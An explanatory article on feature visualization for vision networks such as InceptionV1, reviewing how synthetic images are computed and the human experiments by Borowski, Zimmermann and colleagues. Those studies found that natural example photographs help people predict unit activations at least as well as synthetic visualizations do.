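# Do feature visualizations help people identify what a vision-network unit responds to better than simpler explanations do?

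## What is feature visualization, and why was it expected to beat example images?

Feature visualization is a technique from interpretability research, the field that tries to explain in human terms what happens inside trained neural networks. Researchers pick one small component of a network that processes images and compute, from scratch, an image that makes this component respond as strongly as possible. The result is usually a strange picture full of repeated eyes, fur, wheels or stripes, and researchers hope people can tell from it what the component detects. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2009, and *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gave it the form that later experiments tested.

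A simpler way to study such a component is to search a collection of photographs for those that activate it most. The 2017 article gave a reason why synthetic images should be more informative than photographs. Many researchers found this reasoning convincing, but experiments with human participants in 2020 and 2021 did not support it.

### Units and their activations

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a stack of layers. The first layer takes in the pixels of an image, and each later layer takes in the output of the layer before it. Each layer applies a set of filters, which are blocks of weights that each cover a small window of the input, say 5 by 5 positions. The network moves each filter across the whole input. At every position, it multiplies the values under the window by the weights, adds up the products, and applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with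 zero. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe all the neurons of the network they studied as weighted sums of neurons in the previous layer followed by ReLU.

One filter therefore yields a whole grid of numbers, high wherever the image matches the filter's pattern and low elsewhere. This grid is a channel, and in the experiments one channel counts as one unit. To compare images, the experimenters need a single number per image, so they average the channel over all its positions:

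$$a_k(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} A_k[i,j](x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $A_k[i,j](x)$ is the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of its grid, and $H$ and $W$ are the grid's height and width. The unit's activation is the average $a_k(x)$, which doesn't show where in the image the response arose. On a 14 by 14 grid, the activation is 0.5 whether one position has a value of 98 and the rest are zero, or every position has a value of 0.5. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, took the values before the ReLU step, so their activations could also be negative.

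Much of this work concerns one network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which learned to name what a photograph shows by training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network contains nine blocks of layers, named mixed3a to mixed5b, each with four parallel branches. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing the 2017 article, describes a progression through these layers from edges to textures, patterns and then parts of objects. In mixed3b, for example, Olah and colleagues found units that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit to curves of one orientation. They also found a unit that responds to dog heads at any angle. These detectors formed while the network learned to label photographs, and nobody designed them, so anyone who wants to know what a given unit responds to has to investigate it.

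### Computing an image for a unit

Training a network means holding the images fixed and adjusting the weights. Activation maximisation, the procedure behind feature visualization, holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It starts from random noise. Since the network is differentiable with respect to its input, one can calculate for each pixel how much a small change would raise or lower the unit's activation. The list of all these rates is the gradient, and the procedure takes a small step along it, again and again:

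$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x a_k(x_t)$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x_t$, the gradient is $\nabla_x a_k(x_t)$, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their images with 2,560 steps of Adam, a common refinement of this rule that adapts the step size.

On its own, this does not work. The image fills up with fine, meaningless patterns to which the network nevertheless responds strongly. The 2017 article relates them to adversarial examples, images with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a network give a wrong answer. It traces part of the trouble to operations inside the network that skip or merge neighbouring positions and so leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. To get a picture that a person can read, one has to add constraints, and the name for this is regularisation. In one line, the repaired objective is

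$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a_k(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x)$$

Here $\tau$ is a small random transformation of the image, such as a shift or a rotation, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$ is the average over many such transformations. The penalty $R(x)$ grows as the image becomes less natural, for instance as neighbouring pixels differ more, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The finished synthetic image is $x^{*}$.

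Both additions counter the noise. A fine pattern that activates the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place stops working when the image shifts by a few pixels, so the transformations favour coarser, more robust structure. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses noise directly, but it also suppresses real edges. A stronger remedy restricts the search to images that a second network, a generator trained on photographs, can produce. This gives the most photorealistic pictures, but makes it uncertain which parts of the picture reflect the unit and which come from the generator.

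The default recipe in *Feature Visualization* lists no explicit penalty. At each step it pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. The recipe also changes the coordinates of the search. It adjusts the strengths of the waves that add up to the image (its Fourier components) instead of adjusting pixels, scales them so that coarse and fine waves carry equal energy, and removes the usual correlations between colours. This change of coordinates improves the pictures a good deal, but *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it towards a different kind of image.

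One run gives one image, and a unit may respond to several kinds of thing. To obtain a varied set, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images together and added a diversity term. Leaving out the transformations and the penalty, the objective for $M$ images becomes

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_M}\;\; \sum_{m} a_k(x_m) \;-\; \mu \sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m} \frac{g_m\cdot g_n}{\lVert g_m\rVert\,\lVert g_n\rVert}$$

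For each image $x_m$, the vector $g_m$ has one entry for every pair of channels in a layer, equal to the product of the two channels' values summed over all positions. It records which channels are active together anywhere in the image. The idea comes from earlier work on copying the style of a painting. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two such vectors, which reaches 1 when the two images have the same mix of textures and shapes. The minus sign penalizes similarity, and $\mu$ sets how strongly.

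The diversity term can change what a unit appears to respond to, as it does for unit 143 of mixed4a. A single optimised image has eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. Several of the diverse images have fur but no eyes, which suggests that the unit responds to fur. The photographs that activate the unit broadly support this, and they include a spoon close to dog fur in colour and texture. However, pushing the images to differ can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes.

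### The simpler alternatives

Natural exemplars are photographs from a dataset that strongly activate the unit. Borowski and colleagues found them by resizing and cropping the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set to the same format, computing the unit's activation for each, and choosing from those with the highest activations. This requires no optimisation or tuning, and participants already know how to look at photographs.

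In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) added a version of the example images in which everything is blurred except one square patch, with sides 40% as long as the image's. They placed the patch where the blurred photograph still activated the unit most. Because they found this position by manipulating the image and measuring the effect, the blurred photographs carry information about causes, as feature visualizations do. They also show it in a recognisable piece of a photograph, which makes them a more serious rival to feature visualizations than they look.

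The simplest alternative is to give no explanation. In this no-reference condition, participants answer the same questions without seeing any image that gives information about the unit. Without this condition, researchers couldn't tell how much of a good score comes from the explanation and how much from common sense.

### The claim about causes

Photographs are easy to find, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argued in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation is useful because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". They compared photographs with synthetic images for four units of mixed4a. For one unit, the photographs suggest baseballs and the synthetic image suggests stripes. The contrasts for the other three are animal faces versus snouts, clouds versus fluffiness, and buildings versus sky.

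Zimmermann and colleagues later illustrated the point with a unit that responds only to a dog's eye. The photographs that activate it most will all contain dogs' faces, because the eyes come with faces. A second unit that responds to the whole face could have the same top photographs, so someone who sees only these photographs cannot tell the two units apart. Optimisation instead starts from noise, which contains neither eyes nor faces. For the eye unit, drawing an eye raises the activation and drawing a muzzle around it does not, so the gradient should lead to an image of eyes alone.

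In March 2020, Olah and colleagues repeated the 2017 article's argument in stronger terms. They argued that feature visualization establishes a causal link, because everything in the finished image is there to make the neuron fire more. They wanted to use dataset examples alongside the synthetic images, to check how a unit behaves in practice and whether a second kind of image also activates it. The 2017 article also acknowledges that photographs have a big advantage, since they provide varied examples and show weak and middling activations as well as the strongest. The specific claim was therefore that synthetic images provide information photographs lack about what causes a response.

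The argument is about what an image contains, but in 2017 nobody had measured whether people could extract that content by looking at it.

### Doubts before the tests

Without regularisation, everything in the image is there because it activates the unit, but the image is unreadable. Regularisation makes it readable by adding constraints, which then account for part of what one sees. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged this and arranged the methods on a scale from weak to strong constraints. Weak constraints keep out misleading correlations but produce images less like the network's usual inputs, while strong constraints produce realistic images but let the correlations back in. For example, a generator that has only produced eyes inside faces will tend to put a face around the eye, so the image loses its advantage over photographs.

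The constraints are also human choices. *Feature Visualization*, an essay on the method by Explainable Intelligent Systems, objects that researchers repeatedly adjust the objective and its settings based on their own impression of the images, instead of committing to a procedure in advance. The resulting images will look intelligible whether or not they are faithful, because the researchers selected for intelligibility.

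A related worry is that publications tend to discuss the units with the most appealing pictures. In 2015 the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte asked how representative such pictures are. The 2017 article is less open to this criticism than most because its appendix shows visualizations of every channel in the network, but its arguments still rest on a handful of chosen cases. Borowski and colleagues, who collected these doubts before running their experiment, added that the features a network relies on might be imperceptible to people, as adversarial examples suggest. They also cited work from 2018 in which the easily understandable units seemed to matter less to the network than the others.

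Knowing where a function has its maximum is not the same as knowing the function, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out in general terms. Imagine two units that both reach their highest activation, 10, on a complete dog's face. Shown an eye alone, one unit still reaches 9 and the other drops to 1. Activation maximisation could produce the same face for both, without showing how much each part contributes. One would need to know that to predict the effect of removing a part. Because the method seeks only the maximum, a feature that brings a unit to just 70% of it may never appear in an optimised image, as Borowski and colleagues note.

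This problem is acute for polysemantic units, which respond strongly to several unrelated things, because a single optimised image may contain only one of them. The standard example is unit 55 of mixed4e, which according to Olah and colleagues responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argue that the unit is not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. With the diversity term, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert produced images of both animals and cars for this unit, and they took such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to explain.

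These doubts are reasons to test whether the images help people, but they don't show that the images fail to help. By 2020, Leavitt and Morcos were already complaining that interpretability research relied on intuition instead of testing falsifiable hypotheses.

### How a forced choice gives a score

The main measure in both studies was a two-alternative forced choice, a standard format in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception. The participant sees a set of reference images, which serve as the explanation of one unit, and two query images, and must say which query image activates the unit more. "Don't know" is not an option. Borowski and colleagues also asked participants how helpful they found the images, using a slider from −100 ("not intuitive") to +100 ("intuitive"). Such ratings were not the main measure because a person can find an image clear and still be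 wrong about the unit.

The score is objective because the right answer comes from the network. The experimenters compute $a_k$ for both query images beforehand, so the scoring doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what the unit detects. Participants also don't need to know anything about neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told their lay participants that the reference images were a computer program's favourites and asked which of the two query images would also be a favourite.

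With two options, blind guessing gives 50% correct on average, and this is the chance level against which to read every score. A rough model helps here. If a participant knows the answer on a share $p$ of the trials and guesses on the rest, the expected score is

$$s = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)$$

and so $p = 2s - 1$. A score of 80% then corresponds to knowing the answer on 60% of the trials, and a score of 60% to knowing it on only 20%. Real participants have half-formed hunches, so this is no more than a guide, but it guards against reading 60% as "right more often than not" and leaving it there.

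Chance also affects how many trials an experiment needs. Zimmermann and colleagues gave each participant 18 main trials. Someone who guesses on every trial will get 12 or more right (at least 67%) about 12% of the time, so one participant's score of 67% is weak evidence that they did better than chance. Fifty participants per condition give 900 trials. If those trials were independent, guessers' average score would rarely be more than about 3 percentage points from 50%.

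People may do better than chance from the query images alone, for example by assuming that a network trained to name objects responds to the most prominent object in the picture. So even a score well above 50% doesn't by itself show that an explanation helped. The explanation's value is how much higher people score with it than in the no-reference condition.

The query images determine how much a forced choice reveals about what makes a unit respond. A selection task uses two different photographs, one that activates the unit strongly and one that does not. A participant who mistakes an eye unit for a face unit will still correctly choose a photograph of a dog over one of a teapot. An occlusion task uses two copies of the same photograph, each with a different patch covered. If one patch hides the dog's eye and the other hides its muzzle, the same mistaken belief no longer leads reliably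 to the right answer.

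## Which helps people more to recognise a unit's preferred image, synthetic or natural examples?

Natural examples help people more than synthetic images do. Borowski and colleagues were the first to test this on units in the middle layers of a network. Participants chose the right photograph in 92% of trials when shown natural examples as the explanation, and in 82% when shown synthetic images. This surprised the researchers, who had included the natural examples as a baseline for the synthetic images to beat. The synthetic images still helped, since participants who saw no reference images scored close to chance.

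### One trial

Participants see two photographs, the query images, in the middle of a screen. On the right are nine reference images that activate the unit strongly, and on the left are nine that activate it as little as possible. Participants choose which of the two query images also activates the unit strongly. For example, the synthetic images for unit 720 of mixed5a contain bird-like shapes, so a participant who recognises the birds on the right will look for a bird in the query images.

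Participants answer by clicking a number from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident) beside the photograph they choose, so one click records both choice and confidence. There is no time limit, but the computer records how long each answer takes. After every trial, a green frame marks the correct photograph. This feedback lets people learn during the session which kinds of clue tend to work, and lay participants in particular said it helped them find new strategies.

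The weakly activating references on the left come from the same two sources as the strong ones. The optimisation can also produce synthetic images that minimise a unit's activation. For the natural condition, Borowski and colleagues took photographs from the bottom of the activation ranking.

The queries in every condition were photographs far apart in that ranking. The weakly activating query was always among the 20 lowest of the 50,000 photographs. Because of a small coding error, the strongly activating one came from places 91 to 110, still within the top quarter of one percent. The researchers made the contrast as large as they could because they wanted to measure the best performance people could reach. They warn that scores might be lower with less extreme queries.

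### Ten experts and 45 units

Experiment I had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 units of InceptionV1. The researchers drew 36 units at random, one from each of the four branches in each of the nine blocks. They picked the other nine by hand, one per block, because those units' synthetic images looked interpretable.

Every participant completed 45 main trials in each of three conditions (synthetic, natural and no references), which gives 450 trials per condition. All three conditions tested the same units, but the query photographs were new each time, so nobody could remember an answer from an earlier block. Each session began and ended with trials without references. In between, blocks with synthetic and natural references alternated, and the researchers balanced the starting type across participants. They also mixed in catch trials, in which one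 query was a copy of a reference image, making the answer obvious. Participants missed only 2 of 180, so they were paying attention.

Participants answered correctly 92±2% of the time with natural references and 82±4% with synthetic ones (450 answers each; margins are two standard errors). They were also more confident with natural references, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner, so they didn't gain the extra accuracy by looking longer.

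Photographs helped more than synthetic images in all four branches and in most layers. Both kinds of reference seemed slightly less useful in the lowest and highest blocks. Borowski and colleagues had expected synthetic images to work best in the low layers but found no such trend. One unit in mixed3a seems to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. The stripes are easy to see in its photographs and surprisingly hard to find in its synthetic images, although the scores for this unit were close (eight of ten participants correct with photographs, seven with synthetic images). The researchers suspected that the cause was the diversity term and the optimisation settings, which they had not adjusted to each layer. The result therefore applies to one visualization method with its published settings, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

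### Easy and difficult units

Results varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. For some units, all ten participants answered correctly with both kinds of reference. These units mostly seemed to respond to clear parts of objects or to simple shapes, and their strongly and weakly activating images differed obviously, for example dogs versus humans, food versus cats, or round versus angular forms. Unit 720, the one with the birds, was among them. Zimmermann and colleagues later used it to explain their own task to participants because its synthetic images are easy to understand.

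Participants did better with photographs in one of the two hardest cases and with synthetic images in the other. For a unit in mixed4d, nine of ten participants were right with photographs but only four with synthetic references. For a unit in mixed5b, these numbers were reversed. Guessing would give about five right answers out of ten, so four is no better than chance. These figures are noisy because there are so few answers per unit, but they suggest that photographs can also fail and that synthetic images may be the better explanation for some units.

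Borowski and colleagues looked for what the difficult units had in common. For some, the reference images were so varied that it was hard to say what they shared, which is how Borowski and colleagues explained the two hardest cases. For others, the shared feature matched no familiar concept or was a small detail such as an eye.

Sometimes the two sides of the screen gave conflicting clues. In one trial for a unit in mixed4a, the correct query was a frog. The strongly activating synthetic images contained eyes and earthy colours, and the weakly activating ones contained eyes and something like limbs, so both sets fit a frog. Eight of ten participants still answered correctly for this unit with synthetic references, and nine did with photographs. The researchers admit that such successes often surprised them and that they don't know what clue people used.

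### Does expertise or careful selection of units help?

If reading synthetic images is a skill, experts should be better at it. Experiment II tested this with 10 experts and 13 laypeople, using 80 randomly chosen units from five of the nine blocks. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly (p = .44), and there was no sign that experts benefited more from synthetic images in particular (p = .53). Both groups very clearly did better with photographs.

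Groups of 10 and 13 are too small to rule out a modest benefit of expertise. Dividing the experts into smaller groups didn't reveal one either. With synthetic references, experts more familiar with feature visualization scored lower in Experiment I and higher in Experiment II, but some of these subgroups contained a single person. Computational neuroscientists scored about the same as machine learning specialists. The researchers had wondered whether the neuroscientists would do better, since many of them know similar images computed for neurons in monkeys and rodents.

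Some critics suspected that publications show unusually clear units. Borowski and colleagues compared nine hand-picked units with 36 random ones in Experiment I and concluded that any advantage from hand-picking is small. The difference was not significant for synthetic images (p = .18) or photographs (p = .59) separately, but it was significant when the two were combined (p = .035). Photographs were also more helpful than synthetic images for the hand-picked units, so the synthetic images didn't do worse merely because the random sample contained many obscure units.

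### How many references people need

Experiment II also varied the number and type of reference images. Participants saw one strongly activating image, one strongly and one weakly activating image, nine strongly activating images, or nine of each. Each participant answered 20 main trials per layout with synthetic images and 20 with natural ones.

With a single strongly activating reference, people scored 73±4% with a photograph and 64±5% with a synthetic image (the paper's abstract gives 65%). With nine pairs, they scored 91±3% with photographs and 72±4% with synthetic images. Going from the smallest set of references to the largest added 18 percentage points for photographs and only 8 for synthetic images.

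A single photograph contains many things that might have activated the unit, and further photographs help narrow them down. If one shows a dog on grass and the next a dog on a sofa, the grass is probably irrelevant. The argument for feature visualization is that a synthetic image should need less of this help because it leaves out the irrelevant things. If so, synthetic images should do best relative to photographs when people see only one of each. Photographs were still ahead in that case, but by 9 points instead of 19.

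Three participants stressed in interviews that the weakly activating references were important too. A few described solving trials by elimination, rejecting the query that resembled these references, which were shown on the left.

### What participants thought of the synthetic images

Participants also used a slider to rate how intuitive they found the synthetic images. For each of three units, they saw the synthetic images and photographs that strongly activated it together, and judged how well the synthetic images explained the photographs. The units were hand-picked because they looked interpretable, so the ratings should have been favourable.

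The ratings averaged near the neutral middle of the scale but varied widely between people. In Experiment II, people gave them before and after the main trials. Experience with the task raised the ratings slightly on average, but the increase was significant for only one of the three units.

Participants scored 82% but gave a neutral rating, which suggests that people can use an image without finding it intuitive. The comparison is loose because the three rated units did not appear in the main trials. In interviews, some participants said that certain synthetic images made sense to them, while other synthetic images matched nothing they could name. A few found the synthetic images exhausting to work out, and four said that their gut feeling about these images was more reliable than further thought.

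### The online replication

The earlier result came from ten people in a laboratory, which is a small sample for a general claim. Before running their occlusion experiment online, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether that result held on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The replication is in the appendix of their 2021 paper.

The experiment had 260 participants, 130 for synthetic references and 130 for natural ones. The researchers used a simulation to choose a number that would give them an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original one. Everyone in the laboratory had seen both kinds of reference. Here each participant saw only one, so what they learned about a unit from its photographs could not help them with its synthetic images, or vice versa.

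After an explained example and two practice trials, each participant answered nine main trials, with one unit from each block of the network. All the units came from the branch with 3 by 3 filters. The images were the ones the laboratory participants had seen, and there were 13 online participants for each laboratory participant. The researchers discarded data from anyone who failed more than one of three catch trials, always clicked on the same side, or went through the instructions or the whole experiment implausibly fast. They set these rules before collecting the data.

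Online participants scored 84±3% with photographs and 65±3% with synthetic images. The table lists these scores alongside the laboratory results. Its last column estimates the share of trials on which people knew the answer, assuming they guessed on the rest.

| Experiment | References | Synthetic | Natural | Share known (synthetic / natural) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Experiment I | nine pairs | 82±4% | 92±2% | 64% / 84% |
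| Laboratory, Experiment II | nine pairs | 72±4% | 91±3% | 44% / 82% |
| Laboratory, Experiment II | one strong image | 64±5% | 73±4% | 28% / 46% |
| Online replication | nine pairs | 65±3% | 84±3% | 30% / 68% |

Experiment I produced the best-known figures, 82% for synthetic images and 92% for natural ones. Of the three comparisons with nine pairs, it is the most favourable to synthetic images; the gap is about 19 points in the other two. Only Experiment I included hand-picked units, but they made up a fifth of its sample and were only slightly easier, so they can't account for its much smaller gap. None of the experiments was designed to explain this difference.

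Percentages exaggerate the change a little, because scores above 90% have little room to rise. Odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers, correct for this. Zimmermann and colleagues calculate that the gap was 2.1 times as large online as in the laboratory when measured in accuracy, but only 1.35 times as large when measured in odds.

Most of the change came from the synthetic condition. Online participants were faster with synthetic images than laboratory participants and seemed more confident, but they made more mistakes. Perhaps people do better with these images when they are patient, and people doing short paid tasks are not. If so, the laboratory score reflects how much a diligent viewer can learn from synthetic images, while a casual viewer would score closer to the online result.

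The replication makes it very unlikely that the original result was due to the particular ten people tested. Other doubts remain, because the same research group ran it on the same network, with nine of the same units and the same images. Every condition also included references, so the replication can't show how much the synthetic images helped online participants compared with no explanation.

### Is the comparison fair?

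The photographs may have had an unfair advantage. In the natural condition, the references and the correct query come from the top of the same ranking of the same dataset, so they may simply look alike. A synthetic image full of floating eyes and unnatural colours doesn't look much like any photograph. Borowski and colleagues raise this concern themselves, and they write on their study's web page that they are really only asking which of the central images is more similar to those on the right.

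They reply that feature visualizations are supposed to explain how units respond to natural images, and that this is what people who use explanations in practice care about. Using synthetic queries could remove the photographs' advantage, but success would then show only that people can match one synthetic image to another.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, judge the method by the same standard. They note that the literature presents feature visualizations as explanations of how networks process natural input, and they find that synthetic images pass through a network largely along different paths from photographs. If a synthetic image activates different units along the way, its poor match with photographs is partly a defect of the explanation, not just of the test. However, three of the five researchers also worked on the first experiment, so the paper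 is not an independent endorsement of the standard.

The strength of the reply depends on how the references resemble the queries. Natural references share a photographic look with them, including realistic lighting, colours and framing. Both queries are photographs, so this look can't reveal which one is correct. It may well make the comparison less tiring, which would fit the faster responses. But being easy to compare with real pictures is a merit in an explanation of how a network handles real pictures.

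Shared content is more of a problem. Someone who mistakes the dog's-eye unit for a dog unit will still answer correctly, because the correct query shows a whole dog. Someone who sees a synthetic image of bare eyes may understand the unit better, but they have to find the eyes in the query and score no higher for answering correctly. The selection task therefore doesn't measure the extra precision that synthetic images were supposed to offer.

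For their later experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues took 18 of the 45 units in Experiment I and counted how often the natural references had the same ImageNet label as the query. They found little overlap, which suggests that participants couldn't rely on matching exact categories. But ImageNet labels many dog breeds separately, so a spaniel and a terrier count as different categories even though any participant would recognise both as dogs.

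The effect of adding references doesn't settle the matter either. Nine photographs may help more than one because people can rule out what the photographs don't share, which brings them closer to identifying what the unit responds to. Or they may help because a larger set is more likely to include a photograph that looks like the correct query.

The reply therefore holds for predicting which photographs from a familiar dataset will activate a unit. Features that merely tend to accompany the cause are useful for this, and the experiments show that natural exemplars are the better guide. But the reply doesn't hold for the claim about causes, because people who believe that the eye unit responds to whole dogs will predict wrongly when a picture breaks the usual pattern, for instance by showing a dog from behind. The selection task rarely includes such pictures.

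Zimmermann and colleagues say they got the idea for the occlusion task from reviewers' and audiences' comments on this first study. In that task, a general resemblance to the references no longer reveals the answer.

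## Do the synthetic images help people predict what an occlusion does to a unit?

Synthetic images help a little, but no more than photographs do. Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which would activate a unit more. Participants who saw synthetic images of the unit answered correctly in 67% of trials, as did those who saw photographs. Participants who saw no reference images answered correctly in 60%. Photographs had done better than synthetic images in the selection task, but the two were equally helpful here, even though this task was meant to test what synthetic images were supposed to be good at.

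Zimmermann and colleagues ran the new experiment partly in response to comments from Chris Olah, the first author of *Feature Visualization* and a leading proponent of the method. They thank him by name on the project's web page.

### Why ask about an intervention?

The occlusion task is based on the idea that understanding the cause of something means knowing how changing the cause would affect it. Someone who knows only that a barometer falls before a storm can use it to forecast rain, but can't tell whether pushing its needle down would bring rain.

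The same holds for units. People who think the dog's-eye unit responds to whole dogs will wrongly predict how it responds when someone covers the eyes and leaves the rest of the dog visible. Covering part of a photograph is an intervention because it changes that part and leaves the rest unchanged.

Zimmermann and colleagues adapted a test called counterfactual simulation, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had proposed in 2017. In the original, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and must say how to change the input to produce a different output. A test with free answers is hard to run thousands of times, so the researchers asked people to compare two ready-made changes instead. They describe their study as the first to use such a test on individual units.

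If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond, and people can identify those causes from the images, then people who see the images should predict the effects of interventions such as occlusion better than people who see photographs. If they do not, that would be evidence that at least one of the two assumptions is wrong, but it would not show which.

### Building a trial

Each trial starts with a photograph that activates the unit very strongly. The researchers computed activations for 599,552 images, about half of ImageNet's training set, and selected the 20 that activated each unit most as query photographs, though they used only ten of them. The images with the next highest activations became the natural references, so no image served as both query and reference for a unit.

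They then covered part of the photograph with a square patch of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid. The patch is 40% as wide as the image and covers about a sixth of its area. They tried every possible position and kept two. Writing $x^{(u)}$ for the photograph $x$ with the patch at position $u$, these are

$$u_{\min} = \arg\min_u\, a_k\big(x^{(u)}\big), \qquad u_{\max} = \arg\max_u\, a_k\big(x^{(u)}\big)$$

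The patch at $u_{\min}$ lowers the unit's activation as much as a patch of this size can, while the patch at $u_{\max}$ leaves the activation as high as possible. The correct answer is the copy with its patch at $u_{\max}$, because whatever drives the unit is still visible in that copy. The two patches may overlap.

Nine reference images appear on the left of the screen. The uncovered photograph is on the right, with the two covered copies below it. Participants answer with the same confidence buttons as in the selection task. The practice example uses the bird unit from the first study and a photograph of a bird, a dog and water. A patch covers the bird in one copy and the dog in the other, so the copy with the visible bird is correct.

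Unlike in the selection task, there are no weakly activating references, so nobody could solve a trial by elimination.

How much is at stake between the two copies varies from trial to trial. The researchers measured it with the relative activation difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{a_k\big(x^{(u_{\max})}\big) - a_k\big(x^{(u_{\min})}\big)}{a_k(x)}$$

In an invented example, a unit responds to dogs' eyes, and a photograph of a dog on a lawn gives it an activation of 5.0. Covering the eyes with the patch lowers the activation to 2.0, while covering the lawn lowers it only to 4.8. The relative activation difference is (4.8 − 2.0)/5.0 = 0.56. Anyone who knows that the unit responds to eyes will answer correctly.

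A second unit might respond to fur, and the image might be a close-up in which fur fills the frame. The patch then hides about the same amount of fur wherever it is placed. The activation might be 4.4 for one copy and 4.0 for the other, which makes the difference 0.08. Even a participant who understands this unit perfectly has to guess. Trials like this move accuracy in every condition towards 50% and make good explanations harder to tell from bad ones.

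The position that leaves the activation highest is often in the background, and a patch there often made the answer trivial. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which reused the task, therefore changed how it placed this patch. In the 2021 experiment, people without references were wrong on four trials in ten, so most trials can't have been trivial.

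### Five kinds of help and 250 participants

The researchers compared five conditions:

- **Synthetic:** nine images from the method in *Feature Visualization*, optimised together with the diversity term.
- **Natural:** nine strongly activating photographs.
- **Mixed:** the five most strongly activating photographs and four synthetic images, since researchers often look at both together.
- **Blurred:** the photographs from the natural condition, blurred except for the patch that matters most to the unit.
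- **None:** no reference images.

Of the kinds of reference, the blurred photographs matched this task most closely. Each shows the most important part of a photograph and blurs the rest, which is nearly the reverse of the query with the wrong patch, where only the most important part is hidden.

The experiment used 18 of the randomly drawn units from the first study, one from the 3 by 3 branch and one from the pooling branch in each of the nine blocks. Each unit had ten query photographs, which made 180 different trials. Each condition had 50 participants, who each answered 18 trials, one per unit. Five people in each condition answered each set of 18.

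As in the online replication of the selection task, each person saw only one condition. Before the main trials, participants with references had to get four easy practice trials right in a row, with feedback, and could try up to five times. After that they received no feedback. The main trials included three easy, hand-picked catch trials.

Zimmermann and colleagues discarded data by much the same rules as in that replication and also dropped anyone who failed the practice trials five times. Participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions and between 90 seconds and 15 minutes on the whole experiment. The limits were looser when participants had no references, because they had less to look at. Of the 323 people who took part online, 250 passed and were included in the results.

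The two first authors also answered all 180 trials in all five conditions. They had designed the task, so they understood it and had every reason to try hard. Their scores are meant as an upper limit on what a person can do with these reference images, but they saw the same photographs repeatedly. Both started without references and finished with the blurred photographs. In between, one saw the synthetic images before the natural ones, and the other saw the natural ones first.

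### The scores

The table gives the results as Zimmermann and colleagues report them in their figures. Margins are two standard errors.

| References | Online participants | Two experts | Time per answer (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67±4% | 69±5% | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67±3% | 73±3% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67±3% | 68±4% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred | 66±3% | 70±4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60±3% | 62±3% | 3.9 s |

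The published paper's abstract gives 68±4% for the synthetic condition, while the results section and the figure give 67±4%, an unimportant difference.

Every kind of reference helped a little, and the no-reference condition was the only one that differed significantly from all the others (p < 0.05). If we assume, as a rough model, that people either know the answer or guess, participants knew it on 20% of trials without references and on 34% with synthetic images, so seeing nine feature visualizations let them solve about one more trial in seven.

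Even this seven-point gain may be a slight overestimate. Participants with references had to practise until they made no mistakes, and the researchers excluded those who never managed it. Participants without references didn't have to meet this standard, because the practice trials have no obvious answer without references. Some of the gain could therefore come from better training and stricter selection. The experts' scores suggest that these don't explain all of it, since the same two people did both conditions and also scored seven points higher with synthetic images, though they too had had more practice by then.

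The online participants' scores don't seem to be explained by carelessness, which would push all the scores together and hide real differences. The experts were only one to six points better, depending on the condition, so more care and a full understanding of the task would not have changed much. People also spent longer on trials with references than on trials without, as one would expect if they were studying the references.

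The mixed condition is informative because Olah and colleagues had recommended looking at synthetic images and dataset examples side by side. If each supplied something the other lacked, people should have scored higher with the mixture than with nine photographs. Online participants scored the same with both, and experts scored five points lower with the mixture.

People spent longer on the blurred photographs than on any other kind of reference, but did no better with them. This is more surprising, because these photographs show directly which part of each picture the unit depends on most. Perhaps a single patch is hard to recognise without a clear view of its surroundings, or people may already have found the important part in the ordinary photographs but struggled to apply it to a new picture. The scores fit either explanation.

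### How far does common sense go?

People without an explanation scored 60%, which is better than guessing. To find out how they might have done it, Zimmermann and colleagues took four simple rules that use no information about the unit and applied them to the same trials.

Photographers tend to put important things in the middle, so one rule is to choose the copy whose patch is further from the centre. This is right 49% of the time, no better than chance. A second rule is to choose the copy whose patch covers the less eye-catching region, based on a computer model that predicts where people look in a picture. This is right 61% of the time.

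The third rule uses only the hidden pixels. A patch over plain blue sky hides less detail than one over a striped shirt, so the rule chooses the copy whose patch covers the more uniform region. It takes only a few lines of code and is right 63% of the time, four percentage points below the score of people who had studied nine feature visualizations.

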